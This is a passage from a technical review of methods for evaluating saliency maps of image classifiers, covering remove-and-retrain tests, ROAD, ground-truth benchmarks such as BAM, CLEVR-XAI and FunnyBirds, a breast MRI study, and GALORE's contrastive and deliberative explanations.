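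They trained five networks for every combination and used three collections: ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector. These are the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels, in per cent:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
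| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad, gradient | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The paper reports that the three basic methods did worse than random at every removal level, although its figures put guided backprop slightly ahead of random at 10% on all three collections. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, generally didn't help. Two variants helped a great deal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance instead of their mean.

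The basic methods fail partly because they rank pixels by signed value. A pixel with a strongly negative gradient comes last in a signed ranking, even though changing it affects the score a good deal. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic maps, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, the maps did slightly better than random. The result that "saliency maps are no better than random" therefore applies only to signed rankings from three methods. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or excitation backprop.

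### A different network

The most obvious objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one the map explains. *EvalAttAI* (2023) counts this as a new source of error, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. Hooker's group accept that the networks differ, but reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

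A demonstration in the ROAR paper suggests that retraining a model after removing inputs can mislead us about what the original model used. The artificial data had 16 inputs that shared a common noise signal, and only four of them carried information about the label. The 12 uninformative inputs were removed first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but under ROAR, which retrains the model, it held until the informative inputs began to be removed. The paper presents this as a success for ROAR. But a least-squares model fitted to such data will normally use the 12 other inputs to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. In that case the original model does rely on them, and its fall in accuracy correctly reflects this. ROAR identified the inputs that were informative about the label rather than those the original model used.

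Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its head, though the tail would have worked equally well. A faithful map marks the head, but a network retrained on images with the heads removed learns to use the tail, so accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly. Hooker's group expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant evidence is removed, so they test several removal levels. That drop shows that redundant evidence existed, but not which part of it the original network used.

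Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the network. In a simplified version of their example, each image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the label is the colour of the first. Suppose a poor network relies on the second pixel. A faithful map marks that pixel, but a network retrained without it can still reach 100% accuracy, which is the worst possible result for the map. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the network does, gets a perfect score because a network retrained without that pixel can only guess.

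They also found that ROAR gives blurry maps better scores. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, they removed half of each image without using a network to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one rectangle, because scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that hold much the same information. Blurring a map makes the pixels it selects for removal more clustered, as in the rectangle. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, a simple blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add any information about the network.

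*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a result consistent with this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. When integrated gradients, guided backprop or DeepSHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy held until 70% were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, which give smooth maps, did best, and the paper's own method matched them once its maps were smoothed. So removal tests favor isolated pixels without retraining and connected areas with it.

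### What the shape of the gaps gives away

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the gaps themselves. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test greys it out. The retrained network can then classify the image by which side is grey, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

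They express this with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second term is the class information in the mask's shape. The third term subtracts the part of that class information that the filled image hides. If the gaps are plainly visible, the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask's shape affects the result.

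Rong's group trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10 images, with no pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for some maps, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This leak may also help explain why several methods did worse than random in ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

### ROAD

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the gaps and leaves out the retraining. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

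$x_{i,j} = \dfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \dfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where missing pixels touch, their equations depend on each other, so the program solves them together. It then adds a little noise, because otherwise a network could learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

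Rong and colleagues tested consistency by removing the most relevant pixels first and then, separately, the least relevant first. They used eight kinds of map, all based on integrated gradients or guided backprop. With retraining and a fixed fill-in colour, the rankings of the maps from the two removal orders did not agree (rank correlation −0.01). With the neighbour average as the fill-in, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Using this fill-in, results with and without retraining also agreed well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is unnecessary, and omitting it cuts the computing time to under 1% of ROAR's.

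Consistency between the two removal orders is desirable, but they can agree and both be wrong, or disagree legitimately, as in the earlier example of the two dogs. ROAD also changed the ranking of methods. On CIFAR-10 it placed SmoothGrad first and VarGrad last among the four versions of integrated gradients, almost the reverse of what Hooker's group had found on larger photographs. Blurry maps still score better under ROAD. When Song and colleagues blurred maps before running it, the scores improved in 78 of 81 comparisons, as expected, since averaging the neighbours restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly but can't restore a whole head.

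### Networks trained to accept gaps

A third approach is to train one network to handle images with gaps chosen independently of any saliency map, then use that network to test every method. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a version that masks pixels at random with a probability of 50% during training. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the network on randomly masked inputs and never removes more during the test than it did during fine-tuning. Gomez and Mouchère (2023) found that training on altered images with a modified loss made benchmark results significantly more reliable.

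Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, keep the gaps small enough that they can train the network on exactly the kind of gap used in the test. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. In the test, they blank out each patch in turn and record the drop in the raw class score. They then compute the rank correlation between these drops and the sum of the map's values in each patch, and average it over all images to get the final score. For example, if blanking out four patches causes drops of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the map's sums for them are 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, only the first two are in the wrong order and the correlation is 0.8.

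The gap's position is random, so it can't reveal the class. Fine-tuning changes the network, but apparently not by much. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images from 76.12% to 76.92% and changed its confidence in the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. On images with the most damaging patch removed, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.94% to 53.97%, so the network had learned to handle gaps.

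Of the 23 methods tested, a version of integrated gradients did best on an ordinary ResNet-50, but it scored only 0.25. Grad-CAM also did well, while SmoothGrad made maps worse. BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small parts of the image, scored 0.797 with its built-in maps, though a test that removes one patch at a time suits this design. Signed maps beat unsigned ones, contrary to what Hooker's group had found. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign of a map's values matters for small changes to an image, and their size for large ones.

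Replacing the blank patch with random values or blur, in both fine-tuning and testing, barely changed the rankings. The correlations with the original ranking were 0.99 and 0.96. The number of patches mattered more. The rankings with 16 and 64 patches had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart.

Without the fine-tuning, the same test gave a ranking that correlated at 0.89 with the fine-tuned one. So unfamiliarity had changed the order less than the ROAR results might suggest, though enough to put Grad-CAM and its relatives ahead of integrated gradients. The fine-tuned test is cleaner, but it ignores combinations of patches. In the photograph of two dogs, removing any single patch leaves one dog whole, so every drop is zero and the test can't rank the patches.

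### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues examined how much these choices matter in a medical setting. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their network, a vision transformer, treats each three-dimensional scan as a series of slices and uses attention weights to pass information between image patches. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly and was better at separating malignant cases from the rest.

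The study compared seven saliency methods. Two of them, last-layer attention and attention rollout, display the attention weights and give the same map for every class. The other five, including Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and gradient attention rollout, use gradients to explain a particular class. The study ran the deletion and insertion tests on patches, in steps of 5%.

They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, with white, or with the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values lay far outside the range of the real scans. The fourth, attention masking, makes the network ignore the patch altogether, so it needs no fill-in. These are some of the deletion results, where lower is better:

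| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored close to random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. All the scores were near one third, about what a three-class network would get if it gave the same answer for every scan once the first few patches were removed. With attention masking, random order scored 0.512 and the best methods scored 0.336. Someone who had used only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was very useful.

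The paper's figures suggest that rankings depend less on the fill-in than it claims. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two methods with all four fill-ins, and although they changed places, the differences between them were well within the margins of error. The differences were also well within the margins of error where gradient attention rollout led over the first 30% of removals (0.110 to 0.117) and where Grad-CAM led on insertion (0.637 to 0.621).

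Whether a map explained a specific class had a larger effect. Grad-CAM's deletion score of 0.336 was clearly better than last-layer attention's 0.407. But attention maps don't depend on the class, so Poolpol's group built a version of Grad-CAM that averages over all three classes. It scored 0.475, worse than last-layer attention. Much of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore come from explaining a specific class. However, the averaged version also uses absolute gradients, which alone could have worsened its score.

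The paper lists patch size and the choice between the predicted and the true class as other factors that can affect such tests, but its experiments don't vary them. The choice of class is a concern here because the network misclassifies 43% of the test scans. For those scans, a test that tracks the true class would measure the loss of confidence in a class the network didn't predict.

### What a removal test has to report

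A deletion score of 0.35 means little without the score for a random order, which was 0.355 in one column of the MRI results and 0.512 in another. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends adding the best order that a brute-force search can find, to show how much room there was for improvement. The random order should also remove areas of a similar shape, because networks respond differently to scattered gaps and solid ones, which makes scattered pixels a poor control for a smooth map. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) matches its random deletions to the real ones by number, but moving the map's own mask to a random place would match the shape as well.

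A report on a removal test should state the fill-in used and give results for at least two. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this because the scores are known to be sensitive to such settings. The report should also include some measure of how unfamiliar the altered images were to the network, such as the distance that Picard's group used, and state whether anyone retrained or fine-tuned the network. If so, readers need the new network's accuracy on intact images and some evidence that it still behaves like the original. Song's group ask for a measure of how blurry the maps are, since blur alone can improve a score.

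Finally, readers need to know the patch size, whether the ranking used signed values, and which class both the map and the score refer to. They need margins of error just as much, because two methods may change order through noise alone.

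## Tests where the true evidence is known in advance

Lapuschkin and colleagues could check what the horse classifier relied on because the evidence happened to be a small tag that they could cut out. Other researchers deliberately set up the data or the network so that they know at least part of the correct explanation before they compute any map. They can build images in which only certain parts distinguish the classes, change the labels so that only a known feature predicts them, or wire the network so that parts of the image cannot affect the output.

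### Flowers, pasted dogs and a cyan sphere

In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) introduced an8Flower, an early dataset of this kind, rendered from a three-dimensional model of a plant. In the simpler version, six classes differ only in the colour of one part. In the 12-class version, they also differ in which part has the colour (flower or stem). The correct explanation is a mask over that part, and the score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the mask and the thresholded map. Their method, which picks out the neurons that best predict a class and traces them back to the pixels, had a higher average IoU than the existing methods they tested. But IoU is questionable here, because a network can identify a petal's colour from a small patch, and a faithful map of that patch would score badly.

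Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, asked only whether a region matters more to one network than to another, so they did not need to know its exact importance to either. For their collection, BAM, they pasted objects of 10 kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of 10 kinds of scene, making 1,000 pictures for each pairing. They trained one ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene. When the objects were removed, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A map should therefore highlight the dog more strongly for the object network than for the scene network. Among the saliency methods tested, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference.

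Yang and Kim also compared pictures with and without the pasted object, using only the scene network. The object matters less to this network than the scenery it covers, so that region should receive less heat when the object is there. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient showed this drop most often. Finally, Yang and Kim added a dog-like pattern optimised to leave the network's output almost unchanged. In over 80% of pictures, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the pattern much more heat than the scenery beneath it.

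In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek used a network that answers questions about pictures. Each of their 10,000 computer-generated scenes contains 3 to 10 shapes on a plain grey surface. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" concerns only one of them, so the heat should lie on that shape. They scored the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of heat on the shape, the same ratio as in the weighting game. For rank accuracy, they took as many of the map's highest-valued pixels as the shape has pixels, and counted the fraction that lay on it. These are some of their results for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

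| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Excitation backprop came second to LRP on both scores, but the two methods are closely related. The best settings for LRP used the z-plus rule in every hidden layer, as excitation backprop does, and differed only in the rule for the pixels. The order was the same on complex questions under the strictest definition of the relevant shapes, with mass accuracy of 0.82 for LRP and 0.78 for excitation backprop.

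Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on these same simple questions, and for some methods the settings change the score considerably. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 on mass accuracy with an average colour as its baseline and 0.27 with black. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its developers recommend. Someone explaining a real classifier has no masks to tune against, so these scores are closer to the best each method can do than to what a user should expect.

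Plain excitation backprop did so well, even though its maps hardly depend on the class, probably because the question feeds into the middle of the network and changes the activations there. The map can therefore move from the cyan sphere to a red cube when the question changes. The test uses only the map for the answer that the network gave, and never compares the map for "metal" with the map for "rubber". Arras and colleagues report that they could not confirm that the convergence described in *When Explanations Lie* harmed the explanations, but their test could not have detected maps that fail to distinguish between possible answers to the same question.

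### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) combined planting evidence with removing it. They designed 50 cartoon bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The experimenter can render the same bird without its beak. The training pictures included birds with missing parts, so removing the beak this way does not put the picture out of distribution, whereas covering it with a grey patch would.

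The test scores explanations from 0 to 1 on three properties. One of them, completeness, measures whether a map marks enough parts to identify the species. Several different sets of parts may be enough, so the test compares the marked parts with the sufficient set they overlap most. If the beak and tail together identify a bird and the map marks only the beak, the overlap is one half. The score also depends on whether the network gives the same answer when only the marked parts remain, and a different answer when they are removed. To keep a map from getting the highest score by marking everything, half of the score depends on leaving out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.

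For correctness, they removed each part in turn and took the rank correlation $\rho$ between the falls in the class score and the heat on each part. They rescaled it to

$\dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{\rho}{2}$

and averaged the result over the test images, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation. For contrast, they chose two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture, with no part in common between the pairs. The map for each species should put more heat on its own pair than the map for the other species does.

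They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, though not excitation backprop. These are some of the results:

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | Gradient times input | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
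| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| BagNet | Built-in maps | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

BagNet had the highest average across the three scores, 0.90. Hesse and colleagues suggest this is because it processes small parts of the image more independently, so a heatmap describes it better. Dropping the signs from integrated gradients on ResNet-50 lowered contrast from 0.98 to 0.86, which fits the earlier evidence that negative contributions help separate the classes.

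Correctness was the weak point of every method, and the rescaling makes it look better than it was. A score of 0.59 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.18, and BagNet's 0.76 to 0.52. The maps usually found the important parts but said little about their relative importance. (*FunnyBirds* also allows that a heatmap may be too simple a description of the network.)

The test may explain some of this. The 50 species are drawn at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a bird missing one part usually still matches only one species. Even without the tail, the part with the most variants, I expect about 86% of species to remain unique.

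A network that used the other four parts well would probably not change its answer, so the ranking would depend on small differences in the score.

Researchers still use the benchmark for new methods. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds a saliency map by combining the location of each named visual concept, such as "yellow beak", with an LRP map. On the FunnyBirds ResNet-50, ConEx scored 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrast, which Elisha and colleagues describe as state of the art. But they gave ConEx the same five bird parts that the benchmark uses for scoring as its concepts, and they left integrated gradients out of the comparison. In the original results, integrated gradients scored higher than ConEx on completeness (0.86) and contrast (0.98), though not on correctness (0.59). Comparisons between the two papers are rough, since Grad-CAM's contrast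 was 0.78 in the original and 0.68 in the ConEx rerun.

### Making the labels depend on a known feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, relabeled real photographs of birds. For each pair of species, they kept a picture's label with probability $r$ and swapped it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, the bird doesn't help predict the new label. They then altered every picture that had one of the two new labels, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of one area.

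A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1 - r)$, so a network that scores much higher on new pictures must be using the alteration. With $r = 0.5$ and 200 test pictures, the chance of reaching 95% by luck is below $10^{-40}$.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, they measured the share of heat inside the region $F$ where an alteration could appear:

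$\text{Attr}(F) = \dfrac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$

Here $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. The share should be close to 1 however small the region is, but none of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its heat inside regions that covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a uniform map.

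They also varied $r$ to see whether the maps tracked a gradual change in the evidence. When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird itself becomes a partial clue. Shapley values then give the altered region at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit for a nearly perfect network's accuracy, or at least 70% when $r = 0.8$. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but the share it gave the altered region fell clearly as $r$ rose only when the alteration was a watermark.

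The expected answer is less certain for some alterations than for others. Zhou and colleagues assume that all the useful information lies inside the altered region. That is reasonable for a watermark, but a network may have to compare a brightened area with its surroundings to recognise the change. A faithful map could then highlight some of the surrounding pixels, even though they do not predict the label by themselves.

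### Disconnecting part of the image

The two-by-two grids that Rao and colleagues used to compare layers belong to a test called the grid pointing game. If $M$ is the map for the class shown in cell $i$, the score is the share of positive heat in that cell:

$L_i = \dfrac{\sum_{u \in \text{cell } i} (M_u)_+}{\sum_u (M_u)_+}$

A map that spreads attribution evenly over the grid scores 0.25. The experimenter knows where each photograph is, but an ordinary network can still use the other cells. If it has learned that grass is evidence for "sheep", then grass in a picture of a golfer may raise the sheep score, and a faithful map will mark that grass. Hesse and colleagues add that such a grid may be out-of-distribution.

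Rao and colleagues therefore also changed the network's connections. In their fully disconnected setting, DiFull, the network processes each cell separately and the class score depends on only one of them, so any heat in the other cells must be wrong. In the partially disconnected setting, DiPart, the convolutional layers run across the whole grid, and only the final classification stage is limited to one cell. Neurons near the edge of that cell also respond to pixels just outside it, so a little heat there can be correct.

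The expected results follow from the methods' formulas. Suppose a channel has activation 2 in each of two cells, and only the first cell is connected, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 in the other. Gradient times activation gives (2, 0). Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 and gives (1, 1), which puts half of its heat in a cell that cannot affect the score. This is a fault in the formula, but the new wiring exposes it. The averaging does no harm at the last convolutional layer of an ordinary network with global average pooling.

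Plain excitation backprop would pass the fully disconnected test because no connection leads its random walk into the wrong cell. It would pass whichever class the experimenter asked about, so the test cannot detect that a map does not depend on the class. The test also cannot show which part of the connected cell the network used.

### When a network solves the task another way

Except in the disconnected settings, these tests assume that a network that solves the task has used the planted feature as expected. *AttributionLab* (2023) gives a simple counterexample. The training data was two images, one for each class. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another at the lower right edge. An experimenter might well treat both shapes in each image as the correct explanation.

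The trained network classified both images correctly. It was still right every time when given only the shapes at the edges, but it did no better than chance when given only the shapes in the centre. *AttributionLab* concludes that the network relied on the edges and did not use the centre. If so, a map that marked both shapes would be wrong even though it matched the experimenter's mask. This conclusion may go too far, because a network that used only the top left corner, and output the second class whenever that corner was empty, would have produced the same results. The correct map for the second image would then mark the empty corner.

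Two training images are an extreme case, but BAM contains a more ordinary one. In one version, every picture of a bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did, so the dog alone was enough to identify the forest. The network recognised 97% of the forests with the dog and 78% without it, so it had evidently learned to use the bamboo as well. A test that expected a saliency map to highlight only the dog would have been unfair. Yang and Kim expected only that the dog would matter less as it appeared in more kinds of scene, and they checked this by removing it. The loss of accuracy generally shrank, from 19 points when only the forests had dogs to 2 when every scene did.

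The absence of a feature can also be evidence. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier tests, including BAM, for often overlooking this. In their own test, a picture without a watermark gets its label because the watermark is absent, so they count highlighting the place where it would have been as correct. The saliency methods often found a watermark more easily than its absence. The same problem arises in a two-class version of an8Flower, where one class has balls on the flower and the other has thorns on the stem. A network could rely only on the balls and recognise the thorn class by their absence, so a mask over the thorns would be the wrong answer.

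In CLEVR-XAI, the network might recognise a shape by its shadow, which lies outside the mask. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The results hardly changed (excitation backprop's mass accuracy was 0.82 instead of 0.80), and they concluded that the network also relies mainly on the object to answer other questions. This conclusion is reassuring, but it depends on the maps to show where the evidence is.

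### From artificial images to photographs

Yang and Kim concede that a method that does well on BAM may still fail on real images, but argue that a method that fails an easier test will probably fail harder ones. This holds only if the artificial test is easier in every respect. Grad-CAM was one of the best methods on BAM but came last on CLEVR-XAI. The networks differ. BAM's ResNet50 ends in global average pooling, while the CLEVR-XAI network compares pairs of positions through several fully connected layers. Object size also matters, since Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when Arras and colleagues kept only questions about large objects. Its failure on small shapes is therefore a poor predictor of how it would do on a photograph with one large animal.

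Rankings of explanation methods can change with the network, even when the images stay the same. On FunnyBirds, RISE scored clearly higher on average than gradient times input with VGG16 (0.78 to 0.69) but slightly lower with ResNet-50 (0.62 to 0.64). Rankings probably do not always stay the same between cartoons and photographs either.

Hesse and colleagues are more optimistic, because several of their findings agree with earlier work on real images. They also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, and their results changed little because the networks learned to ignore the distractions. But networks trained on ordinary photographs often learn to use the background, so the same may not hold for them. Hesse and colleagues recommend running tests on natural images alongside theirs.

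Zhou and colleagues suggest a more direct test, using the user's own kind of data. A hospital that worries about watermarks could add one to its scans, train a network that has to rely on it, and see whether the chosen method finds it. This requires much less extrapolation than a ranking on cartoon birds, although the network tested is not the one the hospital will use. Success with an obvious watermark may also be misleading, because SHAP found watermarks more reliably when they were more visible, and a hospital most needs help with the ones its staff would overlook.

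## Explaining doubt and contrast with GALORE

A method that finds a planted watermark can locate the evidence for one class. A doctor whose model predicts emphysema may also want to know which parts of the scan would fit fibrosis as well, or what rules fibrosis out. Wang and Vasconcelos designed GALORE to answer both questions by multiplying several attribution maps of the same image. They validated it mainly with labelled parts of birds and scenes, and also ran two studies with people.

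### Why a map of the whole bird is not enough

Most of GALORE's bird photographs come from CUB200, a collection of 200 species, and usually show a single bird. For a picture that a network labels "cardinal" with probability 0.76, Grad-CAM marks most of the bird, and its maps for the other likely species look much the same. Such maps would be enough to explain why the picture shows a bird rather than a dog, but not why it shows a cardinal rather than a summer tanager.

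Such a map can be entirely faithful. Suppose the body adds 6 points to both the cardinal and tanager scores, while the head adds 3 to the cardinal score and 1 to the tanager score. A correct map for "cardinal" gives the body twice as much heat as the head, but the cardinal's 2-point lead comes entirely from the head. Wang and Vasconcelos use the example of a truck, whose wheels, hood and seats are all reasons to call it a truck, although only the flatbed distinguishes it from a car. *Finer-CAM* (2025), a class activation method, starts from the same observation that many cues contribute to a prediction but only a few separate an object from similar ones.

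### Multiplying maps

Let $h_c$ be the network's probability for class $c$, $y$ the predicted class, $C$ a set of other classes, and $s$ a score between 0 and 1 for how confident the prediction is. Write $a_u(\cdot)$ for the attribution of any of these numbers to location $u$. GALORE's general formula is

$M_u = m_\alpha(a_u(h_y)) \cdot \prod_{c \in C} m_\beta(a_u(h_c)) \cdot m_\gamma(a_u(s))$

Each function $m$ keeps its map, replaces it with 1, or inverts it so that high values become low. Different choices give different explanations:

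| Explanation | Predicted class | Other classes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributive | $a(h_y)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Attributive with confidence | $a(h_y)$ | 1 | $a(s)$ |
| Deliberative, for classes $a$ and $b$ | 1 | $a(h_a) \cdot a(h_b)$ | $a(1-s)$ |
| Contrast with class $c$ | $a(h_y)$ | $\max a(h_c) - a(h_c)$ | $a(s)$ |

The product is large only where all the factors are large. Wang and Vasconcelos compare it to the joint probability of independent events, though they concede that the maps are not independent. By default they use gradient times activation at the last convolutional layer and rescale each map to between 0 and 1, but the maps can come from any attribution method.

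The contrast formula comes from GALORE's forerunner, which Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, called a discriminant explanation. This is how it works for three locations, with A as the predicted class and B as the alternative:

| Map | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Class B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Class B, inverted (0.9 minus the value) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
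| Confidence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Contrast map (A × inverted B × confidence) | 0 | 0.504 | 0.016 |

A plain map for class A would peak at location 1, which supports B just as strongly. The contrast map leaves out location 1 and marks location 2, which supports A but gives little support to B.

A full counterfactual explanation has two such maps. The first marks what is specific to A in the original image, and the second marks what is specific to B in a photograph of class B. The user sees the two regions side by side, for example the white throat and yellow bill of a Laysan albatross next to the black throat and bill of a sooty albatross. Any photograph of class B can apparently be used. The method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) also compares an image with one from another class, and the most distinctive location it found in the original image was the same for 78% of different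 choices of the second photograph.

GALORE explains doubt with deliberative explanations. It takes the five most probable classes, forms all ten pairs, and computes an ambiguity map for each pair that is high where both classes have support and the image is hard to classify. The region where the map exceeds a threshold, together with its pair of classes, is called an insecurity. If the difficulty map $a(1-s)$ has the values (0.5, 0.1, 0.8) at the three locations above, the ambiguity map for A and B is (0.405, 0.016, 0.008), so the insecurity is at location 1, which the contrast map left blank.

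The predicted class need not be one of the pair. In one example, the network labels a bird a pelagic cormorant, and the first insecurity is that its head could belong to a Brandt's cormorant or a common raven.

### What the product can hide

Inverting class B's map always sets its highest point to zero, so the contrast map is blank there whatever the other two maps contain. This is sensible if B's best evidence supports both classes equally, but it can also remove the evidence that distinguishes them. Suppose the head and body have attributions of 6 and 3 for "cardinal" and 4 and 3 for "tanager". Inverting the tanager map gives 0 for the head and 1 for the body, so the contrast map marks the body. Subtracting the tanager map from the cardinal map would correctly mark the head, giving 2 for the head and 0 for the body.

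Classes with very similar maps cause a related problem. If the maps for A and B are identical and run from 0 to 1, the first two factors multiply to $a(1-a)$, which is largest where $a$ is 0.5. The contrast map then marks locations of middling importance, even though the two maps don't differ there. Plain excitation backprop would suit GALORE poorly because its maps hardly depend on the class. Wang and Vasconcelos themselves complain that Grad-CAM's maps vary little between similar birds.

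Their remedy is the confidence map, which is usually much sharper than the class maps. However, the confidence map is the same whichever alternative class the user names, so it can sharpen the explanation without making it more specific to the contrast.

They tried three confidence scores. The first is the highest class probability, which is $h_y$. If all the maps come from the same layer, $a(s)$ is a copy of $a(h_y)$, and multiplying the two only squares the original map, which doesn't change the ranking of the locations. This score therefore can't improve an ordinary attributive map. The second score, certainty, is 1 when one class has all the probability and 0 when every class has the same share.

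The third, easiness, comes from a separate network trained alongside the classifier to predict how hard each image is. It worked best in nearly all the tests, and it was the only one of the three that improved the insecurities. But a map that uses it partly explains the separate network, which plays no direct part in the classifier's prediction.

Even this score may not help much. Wang and Vasconcelos's *Deliberative Explanations*, which introduced insecurities, compares regions with and without the difficulty map on photographs of scenes. The average overlap with the correct objects was 23.80% with the map and 23.33% without it, and the second figure had a margin of 0.82 over three runs. The paper reports a clearer benefit on birds.

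### An answer key made of bird parts

No one can label by hand where a network ought to be in doubt, so Wang and Vasconcelos derived the answers from existing annotations. CUB200 marks 15 body parts as points, including the beak, throat, wings and tail, and lists attributes of the parts such as bill colour. For each species $c$ and part $k$, they computed a distribution $\phi_c^k$ of how often each attribute value occurs. The similarity of two species in that part is

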